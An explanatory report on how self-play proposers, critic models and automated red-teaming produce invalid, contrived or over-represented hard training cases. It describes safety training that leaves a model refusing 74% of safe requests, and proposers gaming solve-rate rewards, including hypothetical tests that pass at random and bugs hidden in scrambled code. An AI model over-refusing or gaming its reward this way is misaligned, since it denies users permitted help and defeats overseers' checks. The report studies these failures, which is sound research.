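# Fabricated difficulty in synthetic adversarial training data from critic models and self-play

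## What is fabricated difficulty, and how do models produce hard cases?

AI developers train their models partly on hard cases, which are inputs that a model tends to fail on. Other models now write, select or grade many of these cases. Fabricated difficulty is difficulty that comes from how a person or model generated or judged a training case, rather than from the task that real users or attackers present. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term.

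Two mathematics questions show the difference between real and fabricated difficulty. "In how many ways can 32 dominoes cover a chessboard?" has one answer, 12,988,816, and is hard because there are so many arrangements to count. "A triangle has sides of 3, 4 and 8; what is its area?" will also produce many failed attempts, but no such triangle exists, since the two short sides together are shorter than the long one. If a model tries the triangle question ten times, it may return several different numbers. If the answer key contains one of them, the log will show a few successes among many failures, as it may well for ten attempts at the domino question.

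People also produce the second sort of question. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) discusses Terminal Bench, a test of how well AI agents work at a computer's command line. He reports that many task authors start with an instruction that works and delete words until the model fails. "Relativity is hard," he writes. "A tricky puzzle is just tricky." Sometimes fixing a bug turns a very hard task into a very easy one. He is discussing tests, but the same method would produce training data.

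### Where constructed hard cases come from

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen or built to make it fail. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a commercial example. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. This makes it a target for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page so that the agent will follow them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to build an attacking model that would find such attacks before outsiders used them. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizing attacks on which the agent currently fails. The training cases therefore depend on which attacks one model happened to find and which of them happened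 to work on one agent.

Constructed hard cases come from a generator, a critic or self-play, and most systems use more than one of these. A generator writes the cases. In *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark whose problems are written by models, the authoring model first drafts a prompt for composing a problem in some field of mathematics, then answers its own prompt with a problem and a single expression as the solution. It may then revise the problem one or more times to make it harder. The instructions leave the model to work out what "hard" means. According to *MathDuels*, the central design challenge is getting problems that are hard, well-posed and checkable at the same time. Each condition that a model adds to make a problem harder can also introduce a contradiction.

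A critic model judges outputs or cases, and its judgments determine what counts as a failure or as hard. It need not write anything. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used the mistakes of existing image classifiers to select a set of difficult but ordinary photographs. They downloaded 81,413 pictures of dragonflies and deleted those that the classifiers recognised, which left 8,925. A limit on repeated errors cut these to 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of those by hand. Other critics give explicit verdicts. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for a chatbot while a classifier estimated how likely each reply was to be offensive. Any reply the classifier flagged counted as a failure of the chatbot.

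In self-play training, a model or copies of it act as both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which answers them. The proposer is also called the challenger, conjecturer or questioner. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the proposer writes a task, the solver makes several attempts, and a verifier, such as a program that runs code or checks formal proofs, marks each attempt right or wrong. The solve rate is the share of attempts marked correct, so three correct attempts out of eight give 0.375. Training then rewards the solver for correct answers and commonly rewards the proposer for tasks with a low but nonzero solve rate. As the solver improves, its solve rate on older tasks rises, so the proposer has to write harder ones to keep being rewarded.

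In many subjects, no program can check an answer, so a model has to supply the answer key as well as the questions. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) notes that the proposer and solver usually start from the same pretrained model, so there is no reason to trust the proposer's solution more than the solver's. In these cases, the paper uses a majority vote among the solver's answers instead. Safety training uses the same two roles, called attacker and defender. The attacker writes prompts meant to elicit a violation, the defender has to respond safely, and a judge, usually another model, scores the exchange.

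### What a deployed system actually receives

The real input distribution is the set of inputs that a deployed system receives, with the frequencies at which they occur. Developers can sample it. In Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a candidate model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* then uses the rate of misbehaviour in that sample to forecast the rate after release. Constructed attacks can't provide such a forecast, because their failure rate depends on how good the attacker was.

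Training cases drift from the real input distribution when their content, or the proportions in which they appear, no longer match it. Some drift is intended, because adversarial training focuses on rare inputs. Past traffic is also an incomplete guide to attacks, since future attackers may send inputs that don't appear in it. Drift is harmful when it moves training towards inputs that neither users nor attackers will ever send.

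Selecting photographs for difficulty can make them differ statistically from a standard benchmark, even when nobody has altered them. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical measure of how much two collections of images differ. The distance was about 0.99 between two standard portions of ImageNet, the collection on which the classifiers had trained, and about 50 between ImageNet and the hard photographs. The hard photographs were still a fair test, since the researchers estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%, compared with about 2% for one common classifier. ImageNet itself may not represent the world well, because its test pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups, so a large distance from it doesn't show that a case is unrealistic.

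### Invalid, contrived and over-represented cases

Fabricated difficulty can make a case invalid, contrived or over-represented. This report uses these three categories for convenience; researchers don't share a standard vocabulary for them.

An invalid case, such as the impossible triangle, counts as hard only because it is unsolvable, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for invalid questions in the output of R-Zero, a 2025 self-play system that generates its own mathematics questions. They drew 200 questions from each of five training rounds and asked a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, whether each was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among 1,317 invalid questions that they sorted by type, 28.9% contained a contradiction, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7%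 lacked necessary information. These verdicts come from one model, and if it sometimes mistook hard questions for invalid ones, the results would exaggerate the decline. But the model that wrote the questions had only 4 billion parameters, so it seems unlikely that many of its questions were too hard for GPT-5.6-Sol.

A wrong label can invalidate a good question. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) includes an exchange in which the attacking model asks how to find out whether a cat is a good friend, and the chatbot politely explains why cats cannot be friends with humans. The toxicity classifier scored that reply at 0.9871 out of 1. The answer may be poor, but it is hardly toxic, so a developer who trained on it as a safety failure would be correcting a failure that did not occur.

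A contrived case is valid and correctly labelled but hard in a way real inputs are not. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a conjecturer and a solver on theorems in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks every proof. In one version, they left out the model that scored the conjecturer's problems for quality. Over a long run, the conjecturer produced more and more theorems whose conclusions join several alternatives with "or", until these made up more than 80% of its output. A theorem of this kind is true if the solver has proved it, but it is long, convoluted and of little help with the problems the researchers wanted solved.

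An over-represented case is a realistic one that appears far more often in training than in use. When Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make their question-writing model more effective, the most successful version drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". People do ask questions like "If you were invisible, what would you do?", but far less often than that. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raises the same worry about examples that people write to fool a model, which in large numbers will probably distort the data by overemphasising rare events.

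Repetition can be hard to spot when the wording varies. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording, but Li and colleagues found that three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from its fifth round. R-Zero applied the penalty to groups of similarly worded questions, and it had split the most common type across 22 groups.

Some cases do not fit clearly into one of these kinds. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes instructions and follows them. After 1,000 rounds of training, it wrote a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank. An engineer might call the request impossible, which would make it invalid, or merely strange. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A developer can repair or delete an invalid case, but only needs to limit the number of over-represented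 ones. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, allowed each particular confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 places on their shortlist.

### Why a safety result needs two numbers

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that elicit the violation they aim at, according to a stated judge. A weaker set of attacks or a more lenient judge will lower the rate without any change in the model. A model can also trivially reach a rate of zero by refusing everything.

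Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measures it as the proportion of safe prompts that a model refuses fully or in part. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) links it to surface features: training that suppresses unsafe answers more strongly tends to make the model refuse a wider range of requests, including harmless ones that share words with harmful ones.

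In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. On three broader collections of harmful prompts, unsafe responses fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the same version of the model also refused 74% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, up from 2% before the training. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* reports the opposite error in one of the defences it compares, which had the fewest refusals because it was less effective at blocking unsafe prompts.

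### A short history

Serious research on constructed hard cases began with images around 2014, when researchers showed that small, calculated edits to a picture could make a classifier name the wrong object. Work on language at first relied on people to write the examples. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), annotators tried to fool a model at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, over three rounds of increasing difficulty. *Dynabench* (2021) turned that procedure into a general platform. In 2022 Perez and colleagues instead used a language model to write half a million questions, which drew 18,444 offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Bailey and colleagues trace self-play to game-playing programs of 1959, and the version with a separate proposer and solver to experiments on navigation and control in 2017 and 2018. Training language models on problems they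 generate themselves became an active field in 2025, with R-Zero, Language Self-Play and Absolute Zero. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes Absolute Zero as a single model that proposes and solves coding tasks while a separate environment validates them. By 2026 several groups were asking why the gains from such training stop or reverse.

### Why developers want such data

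The most obvious reason to use models to write hard cases is cost. Perez and colleagues turned to a language model because human annotation was expensive, which limited the number and variety of test cases, and *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) also describes hiring annotators from diverse groups as expensive. The problem gets worse as models improve. *Dynabench* reports that in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI fewer than one attempt in ten produced a verified model error, and that in another project people took longer to write each valid example as the model they wrote against grew stronger. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, no human participant elicited a reply with a toxicity score above 0.5, which the paper takes as evidence for the strength of automatic attackers. But the scoring system gives 0.9871 to a lecture about cats,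 so the automatic attacker's successes may include replies that a human judge would reject.

Fixed collections of attacks also become outdated. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard cycle, in which attackers probe a frozen model and developers then retrain it on the attacks that worked. The attackers overfit to weaknesses that no longer exist, and the defender always lags behind. When the researchers trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, the attacker's prompts converged on a few themes, including "disinformation campaign". They instead trained both roles together and included harmless requests so that the defender could not win by refusing everything.

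Kuba and colleagues go further and try to eliminate collected prompts, arguing that the supply and intellectual complexity of human queries limit what a model can learn. Their self-play model, trained without outside examples, won 40.6% of comparisons with the model it started from, nearly the same as the 40.9% that conventional reinforcement learning reached with an existing set of instructions. In some runs, though, self-play eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver began answering most requests in Python, regardless of the question.

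## Why does a model rewarded for difficulty drift away from real inputs?

A proposer in self-play learns what to write from the reward it receives for each problem. Training makes problems like the high-scoring ones more common in its later output, regardless of why they scored well. Designers usually calculate the reward from the solver's results. They have tried rewarding failures, intermediate difficulty, and the lowest solve rate above zero. All of these formulas depend only on how often the solver succeeds, so two problems with the same solve rate earn the same reward, even if only one looks like something a user would send.

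### Rewarding failure

The simplest reward for the proposer is the share of the solver's attempts that fail, or 1 − s, where s is the solve rate. This reaches its maximum of 1 when s is 0. An impossible problem always gets that maximum, while the reward for a hard but solvable problem falls as the solver improves.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, tested this reward in mazes. Their proposer placed an agent, a goal and obstacles, and the solver had to reach the goal while seeing only part of the maze. When the researchers rewarded the proposer for lowering the solver's score, it had an incentive to wall off the goal. The solver learned little from such mazes. The longest routes it could complete were about as long as those of a solver trained with randomly placed obstacles.

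A similar failure occurred with a simulated hopping robot, where the proposer applied extra forces to the robot's joints. The researchers first limited those forces to a tenth of the robot's strength, then raised the limit to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. At that limit, the proposer could make the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

Dennis and colleagues' alternative, PAIRED, adds a second solver that attempts the same maze. The proposer's reward is the second solver's score minus the first solver's score. This difference approximates the first solver's regret, the gap between what it achieved and the best it could have achieved. If a wall cuts off the goal, both solvers score zero and the proposer gets no reward. The proposer is rewarded only when the second solver completes the maze and the first does not, so a route must exist.

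The researchers then tested the solvers on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, the solver trained with regret succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the solver trained against the failure reward and none for the one trained on random blocks. In a harder one called Maze, the regret-trained solver succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two never did.

They also prove that if outcomes divide clearly into successes and failures, and some policy (a rule for how to act) succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising the worst-case regret will select a policy that does so. Maximising the worst-case score may not. For example, suppose one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, while another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximising the worst-case score selects the first policy, because its lowest score is 0 and the other's is −1. Minimising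 the worst-case regret selects the second policy, because it is never more than 1 point behind the first, while the first is 100 points behind in one environment.

Regret can also discourage some needless complication. If agents earn more for finishing quickly, a long detour lowers the second solver's score and so reduces the proposer's reward. The proposer then earns the most from the easiest maze that the first solver still fails. But the proposer still earns a reward for a strange, artificial puzzle if the second solver happens to do better on it than the first.

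### What regret leaves out

Regret works less well when luck affects the result. Dennis and colleagues estimated it from several attempts by each solver, subtracting the first solver's average score from the second solver's best. Suppose two equally good solvers each guess the results of four coin tosses. The second solver will be right at least once about 94% of the time, while the first will be right half the time on average. The expected regret is therefore about 0.44, although neither solver has anything to learn. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes a broader problem called regret stagnation, in which randomness or hidden information can keep regret from falling below a certain level, so that it no longer indicates how much the agent can learn.

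Calculating exact regret also requires knowing the best possible policy. Designers usually don't know it, so they have to approximate regret, and the approximations can be poor. *No Regrets* (2024) examined the training levels that an established method had selected using one of these approximations. The agent already succeeded on 85% of its attempts at them on average, with a median of 96%. The method was spending training time on levels the agent had mostly mastered, which is the opposite of the problem with an impossible maze.

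Even exact regret does not reflect how often a situation occurs in use. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car in a place where ice is rare and hard to spot. A curriculum that focuses on the car's weaknesses will include many icy roads, so the car may learn to drive slowly even in fair weather.

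As an invented example, suppose that driving slowly always scores 0.5, while driving fast scores 1 on a dry road and −10 on an icy one. If 1% of roads are icy, driving fast averages 0.89 and is the better choice. If the curriculum makes half of the training roads icy, driving fast averages −4.5, so the car learns to drive slowly everywhere. Every icy road in the training set could exist and is scored correctly. The car learns the wrong policy only because icy roads are over-represented.

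The damage also depends on the ice being hard to see. If the car could detect ice, it could learn to drive slowly there and fast elsewhere, and the additional icy roads would just give it more practice. Jiang and colleagues show that, as long as training covers every situation found in reality, changing how often each one occurs alters the best policy only when the change involves something the agent can't determine from its observations. A language model can have the same problem, since the text of a request may not show what its sender intends.

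SAMPLR still lets the curriculum select icy roads but calculates outcomes as if ice occurred at its real frequency. The designer has to know or estimate that frequency, which is feasible for weather or card games but harder for attacks that nobody has made yet.

### Rewarding intermediate difficulty

A designer can avoid both impossible and trivial problems by rewarding problems that the solver sometimes gets right. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* defines a measure of this, called learnability, as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's solve rate. Learnability is 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds and peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. *No Regrets* used learnability to select levels, and the agent succeeded in around half of its attempts at those levels.

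Such problems are useful in several common forms of reinforcement learning, where the solver makes a group of attempts at each problem and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, none is above average and the solver learns nothing from them. The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a right-or-wrong result, so it measures how much the attempts tend to differ.

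However, attempts can differ for reasons unrelated to learning. Suppose a geometry problem has one correct answer and the solver finds the necessary construction half the time. Its solve rate is 0.5, so it gets the highest possible score, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The question "How many months have 28 days?" can get the same score because it is ambiguous. The answer is twelve if it means at least 28 days and one if it means exactly 28. If the answer key lists "one" and the solver picks a reading at random, the solve rate is also 0.5. Only the geometry problem can teach the solver any mathematics.

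The ambiguous question may also keep its score for longer. As the solver learns geometry, its solve rate on problems like the first one might rise to 0.9, which lowers their score to 0.09. If the proposer keeps writing new ambiguous questions and the answer keys don't consistently follow one reading, the solver can't learn which answer to give, so those questions continue to score 0.25. The proposer will then get more reward for writing ambiguous questions than for writing geometry problems.

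R-Zero, the mathematics system whose share of valid questions fell over five rounds of training, uses a similar reward. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the solve rate, minus a penalty for repeated questions. The first term is 1 when p is one half and falls linearly to 0 on either side. An ambiguous question that splits the solver's answers evenly therefore gets the maximum, as a good question would. This could account for part of the decline in validity, although R-Zero also takes its answer key from a majority vote, which is a separate source of error.

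### Rewarding rare success

Absolute Zero, the self-play system for coding tasks, gives the proposer a higher reward for harder problems. If s is the solver's success rate, the reward is 1 − s when s is above zero and nothing when s is zero. A problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts scores 0.875, whether it requires an original idea, contains a trap or has so many parts that the solver usually makes a mistake somewhere.

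A proposer can't guarantee exactly one success in eight, because the number of successes depends partly on luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the proposer then gets nothing. Its expected reward is therefore (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26. A four-option multiple-choice question written so that the solver can only guess has a solve rate of 0.25, so it earns almost the maximum expected reward.

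*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a variation in which one model both plants bugs in real software and repairs them. A bug that fails basic checks scores −1. A valid bug scores −0.8 if the solver always or never fixes it, and otherwise 1 − 1.8s, where s is the fraction of attempts that fix it, so one fix in eight attempts earns 0.775. The penalties discourage impossible bugs but don't change the best target solve rate, which Wei and colleagues put at around 0.2.

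The table compares the three formulas on some simplified cases.

| Problem | Solve rate s | Failure: 1 − s | Intermediate difficulty: s(1 − s) | Rare success: 1 − s, or 0 if s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible problem | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural problem that needs an original idea | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.109 | 0.875 |
| Convoluted problem with many unrelated parts | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.109 | 0.875 |
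| Good problem the solver gets right half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous problem the solver answers at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Problem the solver always gets right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reward formulas that favor intermediate difficulty or rare success exclude impossible problems. But none of the reward formulas includes a term for realism, so a natural problem and a convoluted one get the same reward if they have the same solve rate, as do a good problem and an ambiguous one. Changing the target solve rate would not separate them.

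### Why the proposer starts to favour contrived problems

Much of the push away from real inputs comes from the solver's progress, which forces the proposer to keep finding harder problems. Without that pressure, a reward that ignores realism wouldn't necessarily cause drift. To make a problem harder, the proposer could look for one that requires a new idea, but it can often get the same solve rate by making the question longer, adding conditions or joining several tasks together. The proposer can easily repeat these changes and make them larger as the solver improves.

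Yu and colleagues observed something like this in R-Zero. Over the first 50 training steps, a measure of variety in the wording of its questions fell from 35 to below 20. The measure then rose again, but the questions were also becoming much longer, and longer text naturally contains more distinct word pairs. The researchers also tested a fixed 8-billion-parameter model on questions from different stages of training, using Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as the reference. Later questions were harder for the model, which the researchers attribute mainly to the questions' length.

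The researchers based that attribution on length and difficulty rising together. They did not test whether shortening the questions made them easier. But their own system, R-Few, which shows the proposer a few human-written examples, produced increasingly hard questions at a steady length, so asking for harder questions does not necessarily make them longer.

Contrived problems are hard to study in R-Zero because many of its questions are invalid and its answer keys are unreliable. A long question may have a low solve rate because it is contrived, contradicts itself or has a wrong answer key. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a subject in which a program can check every answer.

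### Contrived theorems with correct proofs

Bailey and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of this kind, from the experiments with Lean theorems in which one conjecturer came to favour long chains of alternatives. They started with a large collection of mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean, and removed those that existing models could prove easily and those that a model could disprove. They took 5,000 of the rest at random and deleted any that GPT-5 mini judged impossible because of a translation error, which left 3,323 theorems ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics.

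Self-Guided Self-Play uses three models: a solver, a conjecturer and a guide. All three started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every theorem in the collection. For each theorem the solver has never proved, the conjecturer writes a related one that should be easier. The solver makes eight attempts at the new theorem too. The guide then scores the new theorem by comparing it with the original.

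The conjecturer's reward is the product of a solve-rate term and the guide's score. The solve-rate term is 1 − s, except that it is zero if every attempt fails or if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in that round. The guide rates the new theorem's relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has unnecessary premises, which counts as 0 or 1. The final guide score is

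relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero. A complexity rating of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

For example, suppose the solver proves a new theorem once in eight attempts, and the guide rates its relevance at 4 and its complexity at 1 and finds no unnecessary premises. The guide score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward is (1 − 1/8) × 6 = 5.25, before the researchers rescale the rewards in each round. A theorem with the same solve rate whose conclusion joins several unrelated claims would get a guide score of zero, and so a reward of zero. If the researchers had added the difficulty term and the guide score instead of multiplying them, a convoluted theorem could still have earned a reward for being hard.

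The long chains of alternatives appeared when the researchers removed the guide and rewarded the conjecturer only by solve rate. Eventually, 80% or more of its conjectures had conclusions of that form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. Its average conclusion also grew to nearly ten times the original average length. With the guide, both measures stayed close to the original levels.

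The conjecturer may have produced chains of alternatives because their difficulty is easy to adjust. To prove "A or B or C", the solver only has to prove one of the three, but it must first work out which one it can prove. False alternatives make that search harder, and an easy true one gives the solver another way to succeed. A conjecturer could learn to mix the two so that the solver succeeded occasionally.

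All of this happened with correct labels. A theorem earned a reward only if the Lean compiler had accepted at least one of the solver's proofs, so every rewarded theorem was provable. The solver had also really failed on some or most of its attempts.

But the compiler only checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Suppose someone turned the impossible triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 8 into a Lean theorem. If the premises both gave those lengths and required each side to be shorter than the other two combined, any conclusion would be provable. An invalid question can therefore pass formal checking as a valid but pointless theorem.

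### How much did the guide help?

Bailey and colleagues measured progress by the share of the 3,323 theorems that the solver had proved at least once. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this share to estimate its eventual limit. The full method's estimated limit was 7% higher than their best baseline's, which used ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems without any synthetic ones.

The baseline left 1,346 theorems unproved after about 4 million attempts. The full method eventually proved almost 10% of those, though it had made about 8 million generations by then. After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter solver had also proved more theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model proved in four attempts at each. But the smaller model had trained repeatedly on these theorems, so the results show how many problems from a fixed list the method could eventually solve,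 not how well its solver would do on new ones.

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the guide, the conjecturer gave the solver far more provable theorems, yet the solver proved fewer of the original ones at every point in training. Its estimated limit was 65.5%, compared with 67.1% for the full method. The estimates varied by about 1.1% when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, so they advise caution about smaller differences. The full method's estimate also fell by 1.6% when they left out the last 30% of its run, so the gap between the two limits is weak evidence by itself. The guided solver's lead throughout training is more convincing.

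A second version removed both the guide and the unsolved theorems shown to the conjecturer. The conjecturer received only a general request for an interesting theorem and a reward based on solve rate. It produced many theorems that were hard for the solver, but the solver did no better than the baseline on the original collection. In the version that lost only the guide, the conjecturer still produced useful theorems even as their conclusions became convoluted, which suggests that seeing the unsolved theorems mattered a great deal.

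The researchers also tried freezing the conjecturer. It still received unsolved theorems but was never trained on a reward, so it couldn't learn to exploit the solve rate. However, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it wrote, and the supply of useful ones shrank. This version beat the baseline but did worse than the conjecturer trained without a guide, even though that conjecturer drifted towards contrived theorems.

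The measurements may also overstate the guide's success. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, identified flaws in the generated theorems, and wrote instructions telling the guide to give those flaws low scores. The final instructions specifically penalise conclusions with many alternatives, so it is unsurprising that the guided conjecturer wrote few of them. Another kind of contrivance might have gone unnoticed. The researchers did not train the guide, and they expect that it would have to learn for the method to work on the hardest problems.

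A reward based on solve rates also needs a solver whose attempts continue to vary. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with a different algorithm, CISPO, its attempts at each problem quickly became almost identical. Most solve rates were then close to 0 or 1, which left the conjecturer with little reward to learn from. The final result was essentially the same as using CISPO without a conjecturer.

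### Do difficulty rewards improve training at all?

Two experiments suggest that training a proposer on solve rates can bring only small gains, which weakens the case for accepting some contrived problems in return. In one, Wei and colleagues compared their full reward with a simpler one that ignored how often the solver fixed a bug and gave the proposer 1 if the bug passed the checks and −1 otherwise. The full reward gave only a slight advantage. They suggest that a solve rate measured over eight attempts is too noisy, and a single number too uninformative, for the proposer to learn what makes a bug suitably difficult.

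*CompassPlay* used the same 7-billion-parameter coding model to compare training the proposer on Absolute Zero's difficulty reward with leaving the proposer untrained. The reward raised average accuracy on coding tests from 55.0% to 56.9%, but the mathematics score was 47.7% with the reward and 48.0% without it. The untrained-proposer version ran only once, so the small difference in mathematics means little, though there was no sign that harder coding tasks had improved the solver's mathematics.

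*CompassPlay* also tested a reward that estimates what a model would learn from a problem. Training on a problem changes a model's parameters in some direction. The method calculates that direction for a proposed coding task and compares it with the direction that would improve the model on 32 reference mathematics problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Two tasks with the same solve rate can therefore earn different rewards. With this reward, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher in coding and 2.7 points higher in mathematics than with the difficulty reward.

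This kind of reward can still lead the proposer to copy its input. *CompassPlay* applied it to the same 3,323 Lean theorems, this time showing the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and using the proof as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to repeat the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. When the researchers rewarded only difficulty, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1% by the 40th round. They reduced the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem's wording differed from the original's. With that change, the method proved as many theorems as the difficulty reward had after 150 rounds, using 40% fewer hours of computing. However, the researchers ran each version only once.

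*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) also multiplies several reward terms together. It trains models on optimisation problems, which conventional software can solve correctly. A proposed problem earns the full reward only if it is valid, the proposer's own code reproduces the software's result, and its structure is informative for training. The paper reports better results with this reward than with one based on solve rate. But the method derives its structural standard from generated problems of medium difficulty for the current model, so a proposer could satisfy it with problems that no real organisation has.

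### Can the proposer win outright?

Wei and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even if proposers became much more capable. In chess or Go, both players have the same goal, so a stronger opponent forces a player to improve at the game. A proposer instead aims for a preferred solve rate. If it finds a way to reach that rate regardless of the solver's ability, which Wei and colleagues call a dominant strategy, it can earn the maximum expected reward while the solver learns nothing useful.

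Their simplest example is a software test that ignores the submitted code and passes at random one time in five. The solver then succeeds about 20% of the time whether its repair is good or bad. A developer could require tests to give the same verdict each time they run on the same code, but the proposer could then calculate the verdict from the exact text of the submission. The same text would always get the same result, and any small change would amount to another random draw. The proposer could also add an exception to make the original program pass.

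A developer could also stop the proposer from changing the tests, but the proposer could then hide the random failure inside the program and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver couldn't find it. The solver couldn't improve its chances by editing the code, so its best response would be to leave the code alone. It could still make the program worse and lower its own success rate, which is why Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this last strategy for the proposer is not strictly dominant.

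Proposers with less freedom can instead choose one narrow kind of problem and adjust a single feature to control its difficulty, which the researchers call tunnel vision. A proposer might ask for multiplication and use longer numbers whenever the solver improves. It could also join several moderately difficult tasks and require the solver to complete them all. If the solver succeeds at each task 70% of the time, a chain of four has a solve rate of about 24%. If the solver improves to 90%, the proposer can restore roughly the same solve rate by extending the chain to 13 or 14 tasks. The solver would get a lot of practice at avoiding slips in long chains, but none at the many kinds of problem the proposer had stopped writing.

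Wei and colleagues present this as a theoretical argument and don't claim that their proposer did it. They note that even a very capable model might fail to find such strategies if it didn't understand its training arrangement. Their checks also rule out some simple forms of cheating. For instance, existing tests must pass before the proposer adds its bug, and some must fail afterwards. Restoring any one of the changed files must also make at least one failing test pass. Under these conditions, their system improved by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks of real software problems.

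The theorem experiments give the tunnel-vision argument some support. Bailey and colleagues' conjecturer had no control over the Lean compiler, so it could not make proofs pass at random. Without a guide, it still converged on one kind of conclusion that kept the solver's success rate low but above zero. It didn't need to understand the reward, because training would have reinforced any feature that reliably produced the right solve rate.

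Wei and colleagues recommend limiting self-play so that it doesn't run until the proposer finds its best strategy. They would base the proposer's problems on large, varied collections of real material and keep its behaviour close to what its original instructions asked for. The proposer could still learn to pass validity checks and roughly judge difficulty. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without a continuing supply of human language, because if two models only have to understand each other, nothing keeps their language close to the way people write.

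Keeping the proposer close to its starting point can leave the solver without useful problems, as happened with the frozen conjecturer. How much freedom the proposer should have may also depend on how long training lasts. Wei and colleagues trained for 150 steps on about 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Bailey and colleagues' main run generated more than 6 billion tokens, and their unguided conjecturer's collapse coincided with a surge in provable theorems that began only after about 4 million generations. A developer who tested the same reward in a shorter run might have seen a growing supply of correctly checked problems and concluded that the reward was working.

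## What happens when the critic misjudges which cases are hard?

Bailey and colleagues used the Lean compiler as their checker, and it doesn't accept false proofs. Most developers have to rely on a less dependable critic, such as a classifier, a reward model or a vote among the solver's own answers. When such a critic decides which cases count as failures, its mistakes enter the training set along with the real failures. As the model improves, the mistakes can make up a growing share of that set.

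### Why the same critic produces worse data over time

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer runs a model on 10,000 candidate prompts and the model fails on 2% of them, or 200. The critic catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other responses. It therefore flags 180 failures and 490 good responses, so only 27% of the flagged responses are real failures.

The developer trains the model on those cases, and real failures fall to 0.5%, or 50 in 10,000 responses. The critic's error rates stay the same, but it now has far fewer real failures to find and slightly more good responses to misjudge. It flags 45 real failures and about 498 good responses, so only 8% of the flagged cases are real failures.

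In general, the real share of flagged cases is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)w),

where π is the share of candidates that are real failures, c is the share of those that the critic catches, and w is the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. To keep the real share at 27% in the second round, the developer would need a critic with a w of about 1.2% instead of 5%.

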